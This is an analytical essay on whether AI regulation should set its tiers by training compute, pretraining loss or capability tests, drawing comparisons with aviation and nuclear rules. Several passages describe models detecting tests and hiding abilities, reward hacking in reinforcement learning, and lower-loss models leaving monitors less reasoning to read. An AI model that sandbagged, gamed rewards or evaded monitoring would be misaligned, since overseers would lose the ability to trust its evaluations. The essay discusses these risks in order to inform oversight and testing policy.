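Anthropic also separates what it promises from what it recommends. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy commits it to a less demanding plan, and to the full recommendations only where it can be confident that competitors are following them too. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Aircraft makers don't face this problem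 because the FAA holds their competitors to the same standard. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development.

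In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the higher level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. From 7 August the company monitored every use of Astra that involved tools such as a web browser. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Because of Astra and a separate security incident, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

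OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. Acting without proof is sensible when the missing evidence concerns a severe danger. But OpenAI also concluded that the framework was too narrow for the models it was now building, and said it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, the levels covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs "early warning" tests intended to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff review a safety case before the model is released. For the AI research levels, they also review one before large-scale use inside the company.

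In all three schemes, the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Anthropic has promised outside review of some of its risk reports. An aircraft maker also does most of its own calculations and tests, but the FAA decides whether they are good enough.

### Capability in EU and US law

The EU's AI Act formally defines its systemic-risk tier by capability. A general-purpose model is in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities.

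The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The EU AI Act treats availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. The number of users doesn't measure what a model can do, but it helps show how far a fault would spread. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

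The EU's definition is relative, whereas the companies' thresholds are mostly absolute. Part 25 is also absolute, since an airliner stays in it however large other airliners become. A model that matched the world's best in 2024 may be far behind now, but if it could help someone make a pathogen then, it still can. A relative test suits a regulator watching the newest models for unfamiliar dangers, but it is less suited to deciding when a known danger has gone away.

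To apply the limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft, testers would need a scale on which they can say that one model improved twice as much as another. A threshold requires them to decide only whether a model can do something.

### What pretraining loss measures

One candidate measure of capability is pretraining loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by this measure and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards.

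Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. With a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and with 0.01 it is 4.6. Developers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of the training data.

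Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits. Pachocki describes the first stage of training as building a compressor, from which later methods draw out useful abilities.

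Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Before crossing each limit, they would have to reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is attractive because it reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It can also keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary benchmarks, when those benchmarks are no longer informative.

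Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for the loss of 13 models on code from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

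Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, recount some of the difficulties Pachocki named with using loss. It is hard to compare between companies, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous act. Nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but each company used its own data, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on one shared dataset.

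### The capability index

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. To show them, Kaplan compared loss with a composite index of capability.

The index builds on a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so an old model and a new one have often taken different tests. The method puts the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

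1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and a model 20 points above it about 88 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models have taken tests with both.

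The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic's internal version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online reference notes.

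A regulator could use such an index to limit growth, for example to 7 points a year. But the spacing of the points comes from the statistical model, so going from 170 to 180 may add much more or much less danger than going from 130 to 140. The index also averages over many skills, so a model could gain a dangerous ability in biology while its overall score barely moved.

### Kaplan's case against a loss limit

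机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the exchange, gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The table lists four OpenAI models with their loss on OpenAI's data and their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and pretraining loss cannot reflect it. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

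Kaplan also expects companies to let their loss figures get worse if a limit depends on them. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. Either might raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual training goal was an honest research choice.

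Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together, the larger models behaved better. The misalignment score was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

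Kaplan admits that this evidence is weak. It comes from four models at one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it suspected an audit. Lower loss could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that stronger pretraining will also produce stronger monitors.

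The objection about reinforcement learning has the best support. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models. Their scores on the public index rose by 6.9 points a year after adjusting for differences in the loss of their base models, about half the 13.3-point gain of the best such models. If the result holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because capped companies would put more staff and chips into later training.

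Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour a loss limit as one part of a larger set of rules. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and hold them in reserve, so capability could jump if the limit were lifted or broken.

Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds measures of the finished model. These include a capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of staff, and test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. Testing unreleased models matters because they can be more capable than the public ones. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its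 index, against 179.4 for the strongest it had released.

The broader set of measures would be harder to evade than loss alone, but also harder to write into law, because officials would have to decide what to do when loss stays flat, the index rises and the monitoring tests give conflicting results.

### Calculated danger in three industries

Being hard to measure doesn't by itself rule out capability as a basis for tiers, since engineers also have to calculate the NRC's accident doses and the FAA's failure probabilities from chains of assumptions. But they can check many of those assumptions separately, using repair records to see how often a cockpit display fails and laboratory tests to see when a fuel casing melts. They then combine the results using probability theory and physics. AI has no comparable theory for using a score on a biology test to calculate the probability that someone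 will make a weapon.

Another difference is that a capability test tends to underestimate the hazard, while a reactor analysis is designed to overestimate it. A university applying for a reactor licence analyses an accident worse than anything it expects, so the true dose will probably be lower than the calculated one. An AI model that succeeds at a test has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. An AI regulator that wanted the same caution as in a reactor analysis would have to add it, by setting the threshold below the dangerous level of capability or by treating an unclear result as crossing the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra.

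### How much computing to allow during a test

The clearest measurements of this underestimate come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens a model could process while working on a task. More tokens let a model reason for longer, fix its mistakes or try again from the start.

Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. AISI thinks a human expert would take about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

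AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models on cyber tasks, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon of 8 hours or more, the same model would be well below the threshold on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one.

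A legal threshold would therefore have to state the token budget as well as the score, much as the FAA states its limits per flight hour. A fixed budget would soon be out of date. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small to show much of what this year's can do. The choice of budget also affects any limit on growth, since the trend in cyber time horizons for models released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

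Testing models with large token budgets is expensive. The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt at a task costs $500 with a 50-million-token budget and $10,000 with a billion, and testers need many attempts at many tasks. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it finds by adding compute until more no longer helps the model complete harder tasks. It is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. More compute does not help on every task. On a test of medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, probably because models gain most where they can check their own work.

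Some models are too capable for existing tests to measure fully. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. A regulator can't tell whether such a model has passed a 40-hour threshold until someone builds harder tests.

### Models that suspect a test

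An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. A wing doesn't do this, but a car can be made to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. Anthropic's scaling policy accounts for the possibility that models will increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

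This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out. To hide an ability, it would have to fail convincingly across many tasks. Testers can make that harder by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task and seeing how quickly it improves, since a copy that already has the skill should need little training. They can also look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. None of these checks is conclusive, and a regulator would most want to put models that hide their abilities well in a high tier.

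### An early filter and later tests

Capability tests also happen late, which is Belfield's reason for regulating by compute. Staff may be using a model to write code before it is ready for full testing. Testing partly trained versions helps. OpenAI found its warning signs about Astra before release, but it still had to rebuild parts of its research environment while work was under way.

Regulators can use different measures at different stages. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an initial filter and test results to decide the safeguards, which solves much of the timing problem. A developer planning a run above the compute threshold would notify the regulator and secure its computers before training began. During pretraining, an unexpectedly low loss would prompt earlier or more thorough tests. Testers would examine the model again after reinforcement learning, with large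 token budgets, before staff used it widely. Those results would determine the conditions for release, and testers would repeat the tests when someone found a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

Crude measures would be good enough for the early stages, where duties are light. Even a disputed loss figure could trigger a closer look without stopping a project. Only a small number of models would need the expensive tests, and the results, though uncertain, would determine which of the most costly duties apply.

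The filter can still miss a dangerous model, and then nobody may run the later tests. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a filter set at that level would have missed them. The EU can partly address this problem by designating models below its threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

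## Does training compute track danger as weight and thermal power do?

A regulator who uses training compute to choose which models to test assumes that a dangerous model takes a lot of compute to train. In 2024 this assumption looked fairly safe. The compute used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the models that used the most were usually the most capable. By December 2026 the assumption looked much riskier, although compute still has practical advantages over other early measures.

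### The case for counting operations

A given type of model's loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers train it with more compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Heim and Koessler argue that compute gives some indication of danger because models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More people will also rely on a capable model, so its faults will affect more people.

They concede that test results would track danger better, as would "effective compute", which adjusts the count of training operations for improvements in algorithms. But regulators cannot easily get either before training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations from the planned model size and amount of data.

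In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Training an advanced model requires compute, and people can agree on how much was used. Outsiders can also check the total afterwards. For example, a company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the model works. The two papers reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both.

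Small errors in counting training compute make little difference to a model's expected capability. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations should therefore score only 0.03 units higher than one trained with 10^26, which is about three weeks of progress at the frontier. A reactor run at 20 per cent more power, by contrast, contains 20 per cent more iodine-131.

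The practical argument for compute thresholds is about cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from autumn 2024, responded to critics who wanted regulators to measure dangerous abilities directly. It argued that without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests that many startups couldn't afford, though large companies could, and most of the money would go on models that plainly posed no such danger. The argument is strong because the most important tests are still long and expensive. It would be weaker if evaluators had a cheap automatic test that worked on any model.

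### The case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published an influential critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari (2026) summarises it in *Beyond Training*, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also overlook how developers and users can get more out of a model after training. Hooker warned that the thresholds might soon be obsolete.

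Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant challenges but misdescribed the laws. The EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order used compute mainly to decide which developers had to report and run tests, and left the choice of safeguards to later evidence. This fairly answers the charge that legislators treated compute as a measure of risk. It doesn't answer the charge that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, because even a threshold that triggers only light duties fails if dangerous models fall below it.

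Training methods have also changed since legislators chose the thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its Act. More compute then usually meant a larger model trained on more data. Developers now rely much more on distillation, artificial training data and reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. These methods can use a lot of compute and add a lot of capability, but the rules often don't count that compute.

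Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It points out that other regulators use simple thresholds too. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. But the report concludes that regulators should not rely on compute alone, and it recommends that officials be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

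The main defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute should not be used alone. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Ansari, who is much more critical, still considers it a useful first screen. The remaining dispute is over how many dangerous models the filter will miss, and how soon.

### The limits that physics sets

A reactor's heat output determines how fast it produces radioactive material. A 5-watt teaching reactor can therefore never hold more than about 4.5 × 10^9 becquerels of iodine-131, roughly what a doctor might give one patient to treat thyroid cancer. No redesign can make a 5-watt reactor build up a thousand times as much. The kinetic energy of an aeroplane likewise depends only on its mass and speed, regardless of who built it or when.

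These relationships give regulators an upper limit. How much iodine escapes in an accident depends on the fuel and the building, so the NRC now looks at the source term. But no accident can release more than the reactor contains, so the NRC can regulate the smallest reactors lightly without knowing every detail of how they might fail.

Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable limit from training compute. For example, the smallest number of operations that could produce a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon is unknown. A regulator can say that models trained with 10^24 operations using 2024 methods were not very capable, but can't promise the same of models trained with the same amount of compute using 2028 methods.

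Weight and thermal power also describe the machine in use, whereas training compute describes how a developer made the model. An inspector can weigh an aeroplane, and a reactor's licence limits the power at which it may run. A stolen copy of a model has all the original's abilities, although the thief did no training. An inspector with only the finished model can roughly estimate its training compute from its size, but needs records from the developer or its chip supplier to establish the total.

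### How fast the relationship between compute and capability changes

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much a developer gains from more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Separating the two is difficult because developers usually improve their algorithms and increase their compute at the same time.

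To find *k*, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models made by the same method with different amounts of compute, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. The average value of *k* was 0.168. The researchers then found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year for leading models. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

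At that rate, something that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). If aircraft weight behaved the same way, a 1,900-pound aeroplane built 15 months from now would hit the ground with as much energy as a 19,000-pound one built today, at the same speed.

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, and SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, set the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Over those 23 months, a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency would multiply to about 31-fold. A model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026 would then be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^27 in February 2024. A model as capable as the one legislators had in mind when they wrote SB 1047 would need only about 3 × 10^24 operations by January 2026.

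A fixed threshold can therefore start too low and become too high. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations when the first dangerous model would need 10^27. At first the law covers many harmless models. Fifteen months later, the dangerous model needs only 10^26 operations, so the threshold is exactly right. After another 15 months, a developer can train it with 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows as developers buy more chips, as Epoch AI has projected. The regulator then has more models to supervise, and also more reason to worry about models below the threshold.

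### How uncertain the sixfold figure is

The estimates from the three generations of Llama models differ widely. The table shows the yearly gain each implies, with its 95 per cent confidence interval, and how long a tenfold reduction would take.

| Models used to find *k* | Yearly efficiency gain | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 times (2 to 10) | 1.4 years (1 to 3.3 years) |
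| Llama 2 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 1.7 years (1 year to never) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 9 months (7 months to 1.2 years) |
| Average of the three | 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |

A gain of "1 time" means no improvement, which hardly fits the history of the field. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the high Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also warn that algorithms might be improving faster for training runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^21, but they did not have enough data to check. This matters here because every threshold in the US laws is at the upper end.

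The answer also depends on which models the researchers follow. The sixfold figure comes from the most capable models of their time. When Ho and colleagues followed those with the best algorithms instead, the figure was about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate for later models catching up with earlier ones. One reader objected that a few models, including the largest Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, drive this result because their developers probably used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods.

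The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure scientific progress, but a regulator has a more practical concern: how soon other developers can match a regulated model with a training run below the threshold. This will happen sooner if the first developer was wasteful, and that reason doesn't make the public any safer. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, it falls tenfold in less than seven months.

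Even if the training compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, it would fall tenfold in about three years and four months, which is a short time for a legal threshold. The FAA's 19,000-pound limit will mean the same thing in 2036 as it did in 2016, regardless of advances in aircraft design.

Heim and Koessler foresaw the problem and described it as gradual. They distinguished it from evasion, since a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model. Both points are correct, but neither helps a regulator much when the gradual change amounts to a factor of ten in about the time it takes to pass a law. The rate also differs between companies, which keep their best methods secret. Two developers might each report 5 × 10^25 operations, and the regulator would not know that one had used methods three times as efficient.

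### Anthropic's disclosure

The relationship had already changed by 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan's post about loss that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer and that outsiders tended to overestimate the totals. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic did not get below 10^26 simply by leaving later stages of training out of the count.

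Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even without slowing its research. This is a forecast, and outsiders can't check the methods behind it.

The disclosure matters legally because California does not require a developer to publish a report on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Anthropic may publish a report anyway, and the state would still require a safety framework from it if it had trained even one model above the threshold. A competitor that kept every model below the threshold would not have to produce a report or a framework.

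Anthropic has an interest in the debate. Since June 2026 it has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, and the disclosure supports that position. But a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so this interest is not an obvious reason to doubt the figures.

The more serious limitation is that Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. "Most" of a year's releases could include many small models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. Nesov supposed, for illustration, that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since are three times as efficient. A developer would then still need about 10^26 operations to match that version today, and more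 to match the latest one. In that case the US threshold would still cover the strongest models, but only narrowly.

Such estimates deserve caution, because Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered the guess after the disclosure. If well-informed outsiders can be this wrong, outsiders can verify compute only when they have access to the records.

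Training compute is difficult to use as a measure of danger partly because an operation, unlike a megawatt, is not a fixed amount of work. Chips can do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones. Nesov says it is usually twice as fast, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 2023 executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so a developer could switch to 8-bit numbers and reach the same total in less time and for less money.

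The consequences could be worse for a treaty than for a domestic law. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. At 40 per cent of full speed, 1,000 H100 chips would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody would attempt it, but they could perform 10^25 in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten found that a site of that size can pass for a hospital or a hotel in satellite images.

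### Compute as an input to research

Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms, but attributes those algorithms partly to compute for experiments. In Ho and colleagues' figures, the share from better algorithms is slightly lower, at a little over half. Better algorithms add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed compute, out of a total gain of 0.55.

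A company's total computing power may therefore be a better guide to its future models than the compute for one training run is to the model it produced. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to follow: how a company divides up its compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it.

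This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate by company, at least for companies that discover new methods. Once a method is public, or an employee takes it to a competitor, a small company can use it without repeating the experiments.

### Inference and the same model's changing abilities

Developers and users can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer, as AISI did with its larger token budgets. This doesn't change the count of training operations.

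This extra computation is tiny compared with training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active weight for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion active weights would therefore use about 10^19 operations to process the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its longer cyber tests. That is a millionth of a 10^25-operation training run, so adding it to the total would not change the model's tier.

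Small models can outperform larger ones by reasoning at length. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini scores 2.16 when it does this, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, scores slightly lower at 2.09.

The wider trend also supports this. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning over the same few months, so the whole difference should not be credited to inference. One of the paper's four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

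Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. The figures are illustrative, not measured, and the suggestion is more plausible for some tasks than others. Repeated attempts help more when the model can tell which one worked, as it can when breaking into a computer, than when each takes a week to check, as a laboratory procedure might.

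Software built around a model, which developers call scaffolding, can have a similar effect. It gives the model tools and a memory and lets it work through a task in a loop, so that a fairly modest model becomes a useful agent. Ansari finds that neither the EU's systemic-risk threshold nor the 2023 executive order accounted for computation after training.

Transformer proposed counting reinforcement learning or even inference towards the threshold. Reinforcement learning is easy to include, because the developer does it before release, and SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning. Inference is much harder to include, because the amount depends on each user and can change every day. If people run the model on their own machines, the original developer may not know how much inference they use.

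A reactor's thermal power doesn't have this problem. An operator who wants to run a 10 megawatt reactor at 20 megawatts needs a new licence and probably new equipment, while a user who wants twenty times as much computation from an AI model usually only has to pay for it.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

When a developer trains a student model on a stronger model's outputs, the official count can miss most of the compute that made the student capable. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem in its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law. One recital says the total should include compute used to generate synthetic data.

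Counting the operations used to write a student model's training material may not change its total much. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active weights took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and writes a trillion tokens for the student. By the same rule of thumb, writing them takes about 2 × 10^23 operations. If the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24, counting the material raises its total by only 4 per cent, to 5.2 × 10^24, which is about half of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The total still leaves out the 2 × 10^26 operations of training that made the teacher's material useful.

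Counting the teacher's training compute as well would create the opposite problem, because a student that learned from a frontier model only to summarise legal documents would be assigned that model's full total and land in the strictest tier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the relationship between compute and capability would have been misleading for such models, but a regulator has to include them because they are on the market.

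A high threshold keeps some of its value despite distillation. The student model needs a teacher that already has the ability, so a regulator that tests the largest models may learn about a new danger before smaller models acquire it. But the regulator gets this warning only if the first dangerous model is above the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure makes that less certain.

### The faults of weight and thermal power

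Comparing training compute with an ideal measure would be unfair, because no regulator has one. Weight stopped distinguishing simple aeroplanes from complicated ones, and reactor power gave little indication of how often NIST's operators might make a mistake with the fuel.

A reactor can far exceed its rated power in an accident. In January 1961, someone at SL-1, a 3 megawatt US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod out too far. The power jumped to around 20,000 megawatts for a few thousandths of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three operators. Rated power was still a good guide to the amount of radioactive material inside, because the burst released less energy than the reactor produced in a minute of normal running.

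Weight and thermal power also predict very little about who will be harmed. A light aeroplane that crashes into a crowded stadium may kill more people than a heavy one that crashes into a field. The FAA and the NRC address this with rules on operation and siting, and an AI regulator could similarly add rules on access and safeguards.

All three measures leave out much of what determines risk, but engineering progress affects them differently. Better fuel and stronger buildings reduce the radiation that a reactor of a given power is likely to release, and better instruments make an aeroplane of a given weight less likely to crash. A power or weight threshold left unchanged for twenty years will therefore usually end up stricter than it needs to be. Better algorithms make an AI model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, so an unchanged compute threshold becomes more lenient.

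Aviation has had one clear exception to the link between weight and danger, the arrival of fast, complicated light aeroplanes, but the FAA had decades to notice and adjust its rules. On the sixfold estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of ten every 15 months.

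## Is there an AI counterpart to the experimental aircraft certificate?

If regulators cannot use training compute to identify which new models are dangerous, they could limit how people use a model until someone determines whether it is. The FAA does something similar with experimental certificates, which let people fly an aircraft that nobody has shown to meet a full design standard but limit where it goes, whom it carries and what it is for. The FAA accepts less proof of the design because these limits reduce the public's exposure to the aircraft.

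### Who can get a certificate

The eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists the purposes that qualify. Manufacturers use the certificates to try out new designs, fly the tests they need for a type certificate, train crews and demonstrate aircraft to buyers. Other experimental certificates are for air racing, air shows, amateur-built aircraft and some aircraft built from kits.

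An aircraft can qualify for an experimental certificate regardless of its weight or number of seats. A new airliner makes its first flight on one, and so does a two-seater built in a garage. For the airliner's maker, the certificate is a step toward type certification under Part 25, and a research and development certificate must be renewed at least every three years (eCFR). An amateur builder usually doesn't plan to seek a type certificate and flies on the experimental one for as long as the aircraft lasts.

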